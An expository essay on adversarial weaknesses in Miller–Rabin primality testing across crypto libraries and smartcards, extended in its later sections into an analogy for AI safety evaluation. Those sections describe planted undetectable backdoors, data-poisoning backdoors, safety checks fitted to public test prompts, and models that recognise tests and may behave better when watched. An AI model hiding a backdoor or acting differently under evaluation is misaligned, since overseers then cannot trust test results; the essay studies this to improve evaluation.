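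OpenSSL's developers adopted the proposal in full for version 3.0. The manual page for that version, also titled OpenSSL's *BN_generate_prime*, introduces a function that runs at least 64 rounds on any number, and at least 128 if the number is longer than 2,048 binary digits. A caller who uses the older functions can ask for more rounds than this minimum but not fewer, and the developers have marked those functions as deprecated. OpenSSL's *BN_GENERATE_PRIME(3ssl)*, the manual page for version 3.6.4, dated 25 August 2026, has the same rules. (The newest series is OpenSSL 4.1.)

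The current manual gives a maximum error rate of 2^−128 for a 1,024-bit number from an unknown source and 2^−435 for a 1,024-bit prime that OpenSSL generates itself. The 1993 formula with 64 rounds gives nearly the same figure for the generated prime, 2^−432.

OpenSSH, a program for logging in securely to remote computers, comes with a file of numbers for Diffie–Hellman key exchange. In 2021 a contributor to its mailing list discussed how to verify that these numbers were prime, pointing out that 64 rounds are enough even for adversarial numbers, but that many libraries take shortcuts valid only for random ones. Damien Miller (2021), in *Verification of primes in /etc/ssh/moduli file*, replied that he had assumed most libraries had fixed this after the 2018 study, and that he should have checked.

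At error rates like 2^−128, a hardware fault can be more likely than a failure of the test itself. Gunn and colleagues considered a change to a single bit of memory that makes the program accept every composite. Using Google's data on memory faults, they estimated that a given bit has a probability of about 2.6 × 10^−13 of changing this way within a month on a machine without error correction. If f is the probability of such a fault, a composite passes k rounds with a probability of at most 4^−k × (1 − f) + f, which never falls below f. With their estimate, the fault is the larger risk after about 21 rounds, and further rounds barely reduce the total because the same fault affects all of them. Error-correcting memory removes nearly all of this risk.

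## Why the bases must be random and unpredictable

OpenSSL's weak defaults were simple to fix because the library drew fresh random bases in every run, so a caller who asked for forty rounds instead of two got the full bound of 4^−40. But Albrecht and colleagues also found eight programs in which extra rounds gave far less protection, or none, because an adversary could learn in advance which bases the program might use.

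Five of the eight programs used a fixed list of bases. JSBN chose its bases at random, but from a short fixed list. GNU GMP and early versions of Go's standard library used a random-number generator whose output depended only on n, the number being tested. For each program, the researchers had a composite number that it always accepted as prime.

| Program | Where the bases came from | What always passed |
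|---|---|---|
| Mini-GMP | A fixed sequence | A composite of 2,960 binary digits, for up to 101 rounds |
| Cryptlib | The first 100 primes, in order | A composite of 2,329 binary digits, for any permitted number of rounds |
| LibTomMath, LibTomCrypt, WolfSSL | The first 256 primes, in order | A composite of 7,023 binary digits, for any permitted number of rounds |
| JSBN | Random picks from the primes below 1,000 | A composite of 4,279 binary digits, for any number of rounds |
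| GNU GMP 6.1.2 | A generator that restarted from the same state | A composite of 1,024 binary digits, for up to 15 rounds |
| Go before version 1.8 | A generator seeded with n | A composite, for up to 13 rounds |

### Fixed lists

Cryptlib used the primes in order as its bases, with 2 in the first round, 3 in the second, and so on. LibTomMath did the same with a longer list. WolfSSL's developers had copied their test from LibTomMath, and LibTomCrypt could also call LibTomMath's test. Mini-GMP, a cut-down version of GNU GMP, calculated its bases from Euler's formula x² + x + 41, which gives 41, 43, 47, 53 and so on, regardless of the number n being tested.

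Anyone could read these lists in the source code. The Monier–Rabin theorem allows a 1,024-bit composite to have more than 10^307 liars, so 256 particular bases could all be among them. An adversary who knows the list can look for composites that pass it, just as one who has seen a developer's test prompts can look for failures in an AI model that those prompts miss.

Running more rounds with bases from the list doesn't help once an adversary has found a composite that passes with every base on it. LibTomCrypt ran forty rounds when a caller set the number of rounds, t, to zero. Its documentation gave the error after t rounds as at most (1/4)^t, so the error after forty rounds should have been at most 2^−80. The researchers had a composite of only 1,024 bits that always passes all forty.

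WolfSSL had an optional mode that ignored the caller's choice and always ran eight rounds, with the first eight primes as bases. The smallest composite that passes with all eight is 341,550,071,728,321, which Gerhard Jaeschke published in 1993. Two years later François Arnault published a 397-digit composite that passes with every prime base below 307, so the weakness of fixed lists was well known to mathematicians long before 2018.

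### Random picks from a short list

JSBN, a small cryptographic library for JavaScript, picked a base for each round from a stored list of the 168 primes below 1,000. An adversary could not predict which prime would come next, but the composite in the table would pass every round anyway, because all 168 primes are liars for it.

The theorem guarantees a share of witnesses among all possible bases, but not among 168 numbers a programmer chose in advance. Even a composite with one witness on the list would pass forty random picks from it about 79% of the time. So a perfect random-number generator would not have fixed JSBN. The bases have to come from the whole range up to n − 2, as they did in OpenSSL.

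### Bases that depend only on n

GNU GMP did draw bases from the whole range. It used a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output looks random but is fully determined by its starting state. Every call to the primality test reset the generator to the same state. The bases could differ from one number to another, but anyone who tested the same n got the same bases. GMP let callers seed the generator for other purposes, but not for primality testing.

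For a composite with as many liars as the theorem allows, fifteen bases chosen in this way are all liars about once in 4^15 cases, or roughly one in a billion. GMP's documentation gave that error rate, and it was correct for a number chosen without knowledge of the generator. But an adversary can run GMP privately, discard the composites that fail, and send only one that passes. Albrecht and colleagues did this search in 33,885 core-hours, or about 39 hours on their 872 cores, and found a composite that always passes GMP's fifteen rounds on any computer.

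The same search would be useless if the tester chose fresh random bases. Even if a number had passed fifteen rounds on the adversary's computer, the tester would try fifteen new bases, and the number's chance of passing would again be about one in a billion.

Each extra round makes the search about four times as long. By the same method, twenty rounds would take around 4,000 core-years, and forty rounds more than 10^15. So a predictable generator gives some protection if the program runs enough rounds, but this depends on the adversary's computing power and on nobody finding a faster method, whereas Rabin's bound depends on neither. GMP's documentation called anything between 15 and 50 rounds reasonable, and the search was feasible at the low end of that range. The researchers also produced a set of Diffie–Hellman numbers that would always pass a complete check in any program that relied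 on GMP with fifteen rounds.

Go's developers had warned in the documentation that the function was "not suitable for judging primes that an adversary may have crafted". In version 1.8, released in 2017, they added a Lucas test to Miller–Rabin, and no known composite passes the combination. GMP's developers later did the same in version 6.2.0. The mathematics packages Maple and SymPy relied on GMP, but they already ran Lucas tests of their own, so GMP's weakness did not make them exploitable.

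### When a fixed list is safe

A predictable list of bases is safe if someone has proved that it contains a witness for every composite the program might test. Mathematicians have proved this for small numbers by exhaustive search. *Strong Pseudoprimes to Twelve Prime Bases* (Sorenson and Webster, 2015) gives the smallest composite that passes with the first twelve primes as bases, and the smallest that passes with the first thirteen. Earlier researchers had found the corresponding composites for shorter lists.

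| Bases | Smallest composite that passes with all of them |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2,047 |
| 2, 3 | 1,373,653 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 25,326,001 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | 3,215,031,751 |
| The first 9, 10 or 11 primes | 3,825,123,056,546,413,051 |
| The first 12 primes | 318,665,857,834,031,151,167,461 |
| The first 13 primes | 3,317,044,064,679,887,385,961,981 |

Thirteen rounds, using the primes from 2 to 41 as bases, give the right answer for every number below about 3.3 × 10^24. Even an adversary who knows the list cannot find a number in this range that fools the test. A fixed list is therefore better here than random bases, which leave some chance of error. The first twelve primes are enough for every number that fits in 64 bits, the usual size of a whole number in a computer.

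The gains in the table are also uneven. Adding 29 and 31 to the first nine primes doesn't raise the limit, but then adding 37 raises it more than 80,000-fold.

Cryptographic primes are far beyond these limits. The last number in the table has 82 binary digits, while a prime in a common kind of RSA key has 1,024. Sorenson and Webster estimate that their search time grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the limit, so searching all numbers up to 1,024 binary digits would take on the order of 2^683 steps. Some programmers have nevertheless used short lists in cryptographic software. *Fooling primality tests on smartcards* (Sedlacek, Jancar and Svenda, 2020) shows code from version 1.1.0 of the GNU Crypto library that tried only the first thirteen primes as bases.

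However long a fixed list is, some composites pass with all of it. The 1994 theorem of Alford, Granville and Pomerance puts a figure on this: for infinitely many composites n, the smallest witness is larger than

(ln n)^(1/(3 ln ln ln n))

This expression grows without limit, so it eventually passes the largest base on any finite list. But it grows so slowly that reaching even 100 would take an n with more than 10^23 digits. Albrecht and colleagues found composites far smaller than that, so in practice fixed lists fail well before the theorem guarantees they will.

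### Miller's deterministic test

A list that grows with n can avoid this problem. Miller's deterministic test uses every base up to 2(ln n)², so an adversary gains nothing from predicting them.

The proof in *Four Primality Testing Algorithms* shows why small bases are enough. A base is a square modulo a prime p if it leaves the same remainder as some a² when divided by p. Modulo 7, for example, 1, 2 and 4 are squares and 3, 5 and 6 are not. Suppose n has two different prime factors, p and q, and p − 1 and q − 1 can be halved the same number of times before the result is odd. Then any base that is a square modulo one prime and a non-square modulo the other is a witness. Either it fails Fermat's test, or some power in the chain is 1 modulo one prime and −1 modulo the other, whereas a liar must give the same sign modulo both. If p − 1 can be halved more times than q − 1, any non-square modulo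 p is a witness for the same reason. A composite divisible by the square of a prime needs a separate argument.

The number 3,215,031,751, which passes with bases 2, 3, 5 and 7, is 151 × 751 × 28,351. The base 11 is a square modulo 151 but not modulo 751, so 11 is a witness. Miller's test would try bases up to 958 if necessary, but for this number it stops at 11.

The limit of 2(ln n)² depends on the generalised Riemann hypothesis. A Dirichlet character is a function on the whole numbers that repeats with a fixed period. The characters used here take the value 1 for squares and −1 for non-squares. Eric Bach proved that if the hypothesis is true, these characters must take a value other than 1 somewhere below the limit, so a composite n must have a witness there. Without the hypothesis, nobody could rule out a composite whose witnesses all lay above the limit. An adversary who found such a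 number could have used it repeatedly, because the test never varies.

In June 2026, *Lectures notes on number theory for computer science* (2026) warned that Miller's deterministic algorithms might give an incorrect answer if the generalized Riemann hypothesis was false. The proof that Alpöge and Claude found in November removed that doubt. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the result covers Dirichlet characters of every period, and Miller's test needs it only for those that record squares and non-squares.

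The original computer-readable proof has about 17 million lines. Rubinstein reports that Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines on 25 November. By the next day, six proof-checking programs had accepted it.

### Why practice hardly changes

If one round takes a tenth of a millisecond, 64 random rounds take about six milliseconds, while Miller's test on a 1,024-bit prime takes about 100 seconds because it needs about a million rounds. Doubling the length of n quadruples the number of bases, to about four million for 2,048 bits.

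In return, the user would get an error probability of zero instead of at most 2^−128. In practice, though, the chance that a memory fault causes a wrong answer is greater than 2^−128, and a longer calculation gives faults more time to occur. Miller's test might appeal to someone who doesn't trust the random-number generator, but a program that generates keys needs a good generator anyway, because an adversary who can predict its output can predict the keys.

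Anyone who wants to prove that a number is prime has better methods than Miller's test. In 2002, Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a deterministic test that needs no unproved hypothesis and whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of the number's length. *Four Primality Testing Algorithms* describes two older methods, based on cyclotomic fields and elliptic curves. People use these more in practice, and routinely prove the primality of numbers with several thousand decimal digits with them. Neither method depends on the Riemann hypothesis, and both are faster than Miller's test at practical sizes.

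Sophie Schmieg reaches the same conclusion about cryptography as a whole in Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026). Her short answer to what the proof changes is "nothing at all". Even the approximate density of the primes, which programmers use to estimate how long a search for a random prime will take, was proved in 1896.

### Baillie–PSW, a remedy without a proof

The Baillie–PSW test, one Miller–Rabin round with base 2 followed by a Lucas test, is also completely predictable, yet no known composite passes it.

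A Lucas test uses sequences like the Fibonacci numbers, which start 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21. Each Fibonacci number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. Counting the initial 0 as position 0, every prime p other than 5 divides the Fibonacci number in position p − 1 or p + 1. For example, 7 divides 21, which is in position 8. The full test picks a suitable sequence for each n and checks whether n divides the term it would have to divide if n were prime.

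Some composites pass the Lucas test and some pass with base 2, but no known composite passes both. For instance, 323 (17 × 19) passes the Lucas test but fails with base 2, while 2,047 (23 × 89) passes with base 2 but fails the Lucas test.

A Lucas test is added instead of more small bases because a composite that passes with one base is unusually likely to pass with others. In 1980 Pomerance, Selfridge and Wagstaff counted 21,853 composites up to 25 billion that pass Fermat's test with base 2, about two in every million odd numbers. Of these, 22% also pass with base 3. Of the composites that pass with both bases, 54% also pass with base 5, and of those that pass with all three, 70% also pass with base 7. Each new base rules out a smaller share because most of the remaining composites have many liars. The Lucas test seems unrelated to this pattern, although nobody has proved this.

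The same three mathematicians offered $30 for a composite that passes Baillie–PSW or a proof that there is none. Chen and Greene later assembled a set of 1,248 primes and estimated that about 740 products of primes from it might pass. But the set has nearly 2^1248 products, too many to search. So such composites probably exist, and users of Baillie–PSW rely on nobody being able to find one. Albrecht and colleagues, who recommended the test, described its resistance to adversaries for numbers up to a few thousand binary digits as a conjecture.

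Its great advantage is speed. PARI/GP's developers report that the version in their mathematics package takes about as long as three Miller–Rabin rounds. A program can also combine a Lucas test with random Miller–Rabin bases, as Java does. The proven bound of 4^−t still holds, and a composite must also pass the Lucas test to be accepted as prime.

Roeckx (2018), in *Is this still relevant to OpenSSL?*, told the OpenSSL mailing list that work on a Lucas test had begun and that Baillie–PSW would follow after version 1.1.1. For version 3.0, the developers chose Massimo and Paterson's test instead.

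### A simpler interface, and cards that skipped the test

Massimo and Paterson blamed many of the mistakes on the interface, the set of choices that a library leaves to the programmer who calls it. Interfaces were complicated, and the documentation was often unclear about how reliable a test was. LibTomMath, for example, let users choose the number of rounds and included a function that calculated how many would bring the error below 2^−96. That bound did not apply to a number chosen to defeat the library's fixed list of bases.

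Their own interface takes only n, so the programmer has nothing to choose. The library's developers have to get the bases right only once for everyone who uses it.

This only helps if the program calls the test. In the smartcard study, Sedlacek and colleagues examined nine cards from five major manufacturers, all built on JavaCard, a common platform for cards that hold cryptographic keys. The cards must contain a primality test, because they can generate RSA keys, but JavaCard gives application programmers no way to call it, and the manufacturers keep their code secret. So the researchers supplied composites where the cards expected primes, in the settings for signatures and key exchange, and watched for errors, delays and crashes. In each experiment they tried a hundred different inputs, ten times each.

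Eight of the nine cards did not test these numbers for primality, and the ninth, Athena IDProtect, probably did. Attacking the eight therefore did not require composites designed to deceive Miller–Rabin. Some crashed or stopped responding when they received an ordinary composite, but others produced signatures from which the researchers could recover the private key. An adversary would first need to control the card's settings. Sedlacek and colleagues point out that the international standard for electronic passports allows one side to send such settings to the other.

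They notified the manufacturers in the summer of 2019 and recommended either Miller–Rabin with random bases or Baillie–PSW. Cards already in use could not be patched because the code that checks the settings is in read-only memory.

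## Testing a model on many prompts

If an AI model takes the place of n and test prompts take the place of bases, a prompt that triggers a harmful answer is a witness. One witness proves that the model has a fault, unless the judge mislabeled the answer. The value of a run of harmless answers as evidence depends on how many prompts would expose a fault if the model had one.

### No minimum share of witnesses

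For any odd composite number, at least three quarters of the possible bases reveal that it is composite, but no theorem guarantees a minimum share of prompts that reveal a fault in a model. A fault may appear on half of all prompts or on one in a million.

Suppose one prompt in a million triggers the fault. A random prompt misses it with probability 0.999999, and N independent random prompts all miss it with probability 0.999999^N, which is 99% for N = 10,000. To have a 95% chance of finding the fault, the developer needs about 3 million prompts.

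| Share of prompts that trigger the fault | Chance that 40 random prompts all miss it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of finding it | Prompts needed to cut the chance of missing it to 2^−80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 4 | 2^−80 | 3 | 40 |
| 1 in 100 | 67% | 299 | about 5,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.6% | about 30,000 | about 550,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.996% | about 3 million | about 55 million |

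If witnesses are rare, a developer can compensate by running more tests, as long as somebody has proved a minimum for the share of prompts that are witnesses. If every faulty model failed on at least one prompt in a million, 55 million random prompts would give the same assurance as forty rounds of Miller–Rabin. Without a proven minimum, the developer can't tell how many prompts are enough.

The comparison is also imperfect because a prompt that reveals a model's fault also causes the damage, whereas a witness in primality testing only reveals that n is composite. A fault that one prompt in a million triggers is nearly harmless when prompts arrive at random, but an adversary looks for such prompts and can reuse or share any that work.

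### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple way to turn a run of passes into an upper limit on the failure rate. Let p be the share of prompts that trigger a harmful answer, among all the prompts the tester might have drawn. The chance of N passes in a row is (1 − p)^N. If p were so large that this chance was below 5%, N passes would be a surprising result, so the tester rules out values of p that large. The limit is the value for which

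(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so after N tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, p, is about 3/N. This is called the rule of three.

After 10,000 passes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the model's failure rate is 0.03%. After forty passes, it is about 7%, so a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in fifteen could still have passed. Like Rabin's bound, the 95% describes how reliable the procedure is over repeated use, not the probability that this particular model's failure rate is below the limit.

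The same equation shows why forty rounds are enough for a primality test. Replacing 0.05 with 2^−80 and setting N to 40 gives p = 3/4, so at that level of confidence, forty passes rule out only faults that at least three quarters of the draws would expose. Every odd composite is exposed at least that often, but a model can have rarer faults, which forty passes would not rule out at that level.

The limit also applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the prompts. If a developer draws 300,000 prompts from ordinary use and sees no failures, the failure rate in ordinary use is probably below 1 in 100,000. But the model might fail every time on some unusual kind of prompt that makes up one in ten million ordinary prompts. An adversary who sends only prompts of that kind will always succeed, even though the developer's limit is correct. OpenSSL's users had the same problem when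 they applied an estimate for random numbers to numbers that somebody else had chosen.

Two further conditions are easy to break. First, the prompts must be independent. If 10,000 prompts consist of 100 requests, each reworded 100 times, they may provide little more evidence than 100 prompts would. Second, the developer must finish the model before drawing the prompts. A developer who fixes every failure and then reruns the same prompts will get a perfect score, but that score only shows that the fixes worked on those prompts.

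Even choosing the right distribution of prompts is hard. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts that other researchers had used to compare attacks. Of the ten about political activities, they judged one clearly forbidden by OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. The failure rate on these prompts is therefore a poor measure of how often a model answers requests that the policy forbids.

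### Planted faults

The faults discussed so far were accidental, but a dishonest supplier could also plant one and make it as hard to find as possible. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that such a supplier can reduce the share of witnesses almost to zero.

They give the example of a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a random sample of past applications. But the company may have planted a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details. Random spot-checks will miss wrong decisions on rare inputs.

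The theorem rests on one assumption, that one-way functions exist. These are functions that a computer can calculate quickly but that no feasible computation can reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most cryptographers believe they do, and secure digital signatures depend on them. If they exist, then for every training procedure there is a way to plant a backdoor with these properties:

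- Whoever holds a secret key can slightly change an input so that the classifier gives the output they want.
- A tester without the key, who can only submit inputs and see the outputs, has a negligible chance of telling the classifier from an honestly trained one in any feasible amount of time.
- Seeing examples of the changed inputs doesn't help anyone without the key to make new ones.

"Negligible" here means that, as the key gets longer, the chance shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of the key's length.

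The tester in this theorem can choose each input based on all the earlier answers, which makes the tester much stronger than one who draws prompts at random. Even so, the tester will almost certainly not find an input that activates the backdoor. Therefore, if one-way functions exist, any feasible way of drawing test inputs will leave some models with a negligible share of witnesses, so nobody can prove a version of Rabin's bound that covers every model.

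The theorem is about classifiers, so it applies most directly to safety checks, many of which are classifiers. It also assumes a supplier who sets out to deceive. Cryptography doesn't hide an honest developer's accidental faults, and ordinary testing finds many of them. A tester who can read the model's weights (its internal numbers) may notice a planted backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden from a tester with all the weights and training data, but only for particular kinds of small network and under stronger assumptions.

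Many backdoors enter a model through poisoned data, examples that an attacker slips into the training set with labels that teach the model to misbehave when a trigger appears. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a backdoor planted only through such labels can't have the protection of the 2022 theorem. If training on labelled examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. If the trigger is too complicated to learn from examples, the model won't learn it either.

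Kaneko's experiments on four language models were consistent with this. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret was simple, and both stayed at the level of guessing when it was cryptographically hard. But the defender must already have examples of the trigger, and random prompts are unlikely to include any if the trigger is rare. The result also does not contradict the 2022 theorem, because the attacker in that theorem can tamper with more than the labels.

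### Who chooses the test prompts

Miller–Rabin also requires that the supplier of n cannot predict the bases, which is why programs that used fixed lists of bases accepted composites constructed to pass them. An AI developer can fit a model to a list of test prompts without meaning to. Developers collect much of their training data from the internet, where public lists of test prompts circulate, and a model trained on those prompts may handle them well but similar ones badly.

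In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available safety checks from developers including Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba. Each check classified 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that Young had written. Every check did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the best overall score, fell from 91.0% correct on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

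Part of this fall comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only ten of the new ones were, so a check that lets nearly everything through will score better on the public set. The last two columns of the table remove this effect. They are calculated from Young's totals, and the ranges cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

| Safety check | Correct, public prompts | Correct, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
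|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The fall is real and large for the three checks with the best public scores. But LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about the same small share of harmful prompts in both sets, even though its overall score halved.

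The experiment can't show why the best checks fell so far. They may have been trained on the public prompts, but the new prompts were also harder, since Young designed them to be less openly harmful. Young acknowledges that the results don't prove contamination. Separating the two explanations would require comparing public prompts with new ones of equal difficulty.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger gap for a detector called protectai-v2. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was a perfect 1.000 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data. It was 0.000 on 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors, a set that appeared after the detector's release. Here too the two sets differ in kind, so memorisation is only one possible cause. JBB-Behaviors comes from JailbreakBench, one of the public sources in Young's study.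 Prompts that are new to one model may have been in another model's training data.

One remedy is to let an independent evaluator choose the prompts and keep them secret. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark in which MLCommons, a non-profit industry association, does this. The benchmark has 12,000 practice prompts, a tenth of them public, and another 12,000, kept confidential, for the official grade. The organisers also hold some prompts in reserve. If systems start to do better on the official prompts than on the reserve, developers have probably fitted their systems to the official set.

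This is much better than a public list, but the official set is still a list that the evaluators reuse. An evaluator who tests a model on its developer's servers must also trust the developer not to keep the prompts. Fresh prompts for every test would avoid both problems, but they would be expensive to write and would make grades harder to compare from year to year. They would also not guarantee a minimum share of witnesses. Ghosh and colleagues warn that no evaluation system can guarantee safety.

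### Models that recognise a test

A number doesn't change when it is tested, but a language model may behave differently in a test. This can happen even if nobody could have predicted the prompts, because they may still look like test prompts.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. It asked twelve models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The main measure is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random one from real use. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Each company's newest model scored highest among that company's models, so later models may well do better.

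Those scores are for models answering a direct question, worded to get the best performance from each one. They don't show that a model thinks about tests when nobody asks, or acts on what it concludes. Li and colleagues also found that which model had written a real-use transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings.

It is tempting to read a model's written reasoning and look for remarks such as "this appears to be a test". Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that such remarks are a poor guide. They examined six openly available models and could partly separate test prompts from real ones by looking at the models' internal activity. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign that the model had recognised a test. The internal signal also barely predicted which answers would contain one.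 (The internal signal may partly reflect differences in subject and style, since the test prompts came from benchmarks and the real ones from chats.)

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which researchers directly altered the internal signal of recognition, which changed how often the model complied with harmful requests. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that remarks about being tested had little effect on what reasoning models did.

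Some evaluators already take this problem seriously. Heidari and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's own reporting in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a new model. The evaluator considered the results unreliable because the model had so often mentioned being tested.

If a model recognises nine in ten tests as tests and always behaves well on those, only about 1,000 of 10,000 passes are informative about real use. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate in real use, instead of 3 in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, the passes set no limit on that rate.

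### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

The rule of three treats every test as a pass or fail. Since a language model draws its answers at random, treating tests this way ignores how close each prompt came to producing a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used that information to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test.

The researchers define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. Most prompts have a tiny elicitation probability, and most of the risk comes from the few with the highest. As people send more prompts, the highest elicitation probability among them is likely to rise. The researchers found that it rises in a regular way, so a tester can measure the trend on a small sample and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

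In the researchers' forecasting model, the worst prompt's elicitation probability is written as 10^−e, and each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies e by the same factor. If the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4, e has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. The forecast value of e is then about 2.7 for the worst prompt in 10,000, a probability of 0.2%, and about 1.8 for the worst in 100,000, a probability of 1.7%. A tester who had asked each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably have seen no failures, even though the forecast for 100,000 prompts includes one that elicits a failure about one time in sixty.

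The tester fits a straight line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the sample, plotted on a suitable logarithmic scale. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to elicit instructions for making it. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. Some misses were much larger, and the average error over all the forecasts was a factor of about 50. The forecasts understated the risk in 34% of cases. A simpler method,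 which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst ten, did so in 72%.

Most of these figures use the probability of one specific harmful answer, which a researcher can calculate without generating any text. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for useful instructions. They correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed on more than half of its tries 75% of the time.

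Forecasting lets a developer learn much more from 1,000 prompts than the rule of three suggests, and act before a rare failure happens. But a forecast is an estimate and may be too high or too low, whereas the Miller–Rabin bound of 4^−t is proven. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, while a popular service handles billions of prompts a day. They also drew the sample and the later prompts from the same distribution, and note that real adversaries may adjust their prompts to the model.

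Forecasting also relies on the worst prompts in a small sample being milder versions of the worst prompts in a large one. A planted backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe produces no such milder failures. A tester without the key sees the same behaviour as in a clean model, and so makes the same forecast.

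## Running a safety check several times on the same prompt

A developer can run a safety check many times on one prompt x instead of testing a model on many prompts. The prompt x corresponds to the number n that Miller–Rabin tests. In both cases, the adversary chooses the input first and the test draws its randomness afterwards.

Suppose the check is a language model that samples its verdict at random, so it may flag a harmful prompt on one run and pass it on the next. Let the miss probability q(x) be the chance that a single run passes the harmful prompt x. If the runs are independent and one flag blocks a prompt, x gets through all t runs with probability q(x)^t.

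If q(x) were at most 1/4 for every harmful prompt, forty runs would bring the chance of a miss to 4^−40 or less, as for composite numbers. But nobody has proved such a limit for a real safety check. A developer can only estimate the average of q(x) on a sample of harmful prompts, and a low average does not rule out a few prompts that nearly always pass.

### Averages and hard cases

If q is the probability that one run of the check misses a given harmful prompt, the residual failure rate after t runs is E[q^t], the average of q^t over all harmful prompts. This is generally not equal to (E[q])^t, the average miss probability raised to the power t.

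Suppose the check's miss probability q is 0.1 for 99% of harmful prompts and 1 for the other 1%, which are hard cases it never catches. The average miss probability is then 0.109.

| Runs | Naive estimate, (E[q])^t | True residual, E[q^t] | Hard cases among the prompts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 10.9% | 9% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.1% | 91% |
| 5 | 0.0015% | 1.0% | 99.9% |
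| 10 | 0.00000002% | 1.0% | almost 100% |

After five runs, the true residual is about 650 times the naive estimate. The first few runs remove nearly all the ordinary prompts, and the hard cases pass every further run. An adversary who submits only hard cases always succeeds, like someone who gives Fermat's test only Carmichael numbers with huge prime factors.

If the hard cases had q = 0.99 instead of 1, repeating the check would eventually catch them, but it would take thousands of runs to bring their chance of passing every run below 2^−80.

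Software engineers met the same problem in the 1980s. To make critical programs more reliable, some had separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote on each output, hoping that they would fail independently. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved that the versions fail independently overall only if the share of programmers whose version would fail is the same for practically every input. But some inputs are harder than others. For a flight-control program, landing in turbulent wind is harder than level flight in calm air. If one version fails on an input, the input was probably a hard one, so the next version is more likely to fail too.

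Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, extended the argument to using one fault-finding method repeatedly. For two runs, the gap between the true residual and the naive estimate is the variance of q:

E[q²] − (E[q])² = Var(q)

In the example, the variance is 1.99% − 1.19% = 0.80%. A variance is never negative, so the naive estimate is never too high, and it is exact only if every prompt is equally hard. By Jensen's inequality, the same holds for any number of runs.

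### Shared errors on a single prompt

The 1% floor appears even though the runs on each prompt in the example are independent. Repeating the check can also fail to help when every prompt is equally hard, if the runs on a prompt make the same errors.

Suppose q = 0.1 for every harmful prompt, but to save money the software stores the first verdict and returns it for the other four runs. The chance of missing a harmful prompt is then 10% instead of 0.001%. A primality test would have the same fault if it picked one random base and used powers of it as the later bases. Drawing fresh randomness for every run fixes this fault but doesn't help with hard cases.

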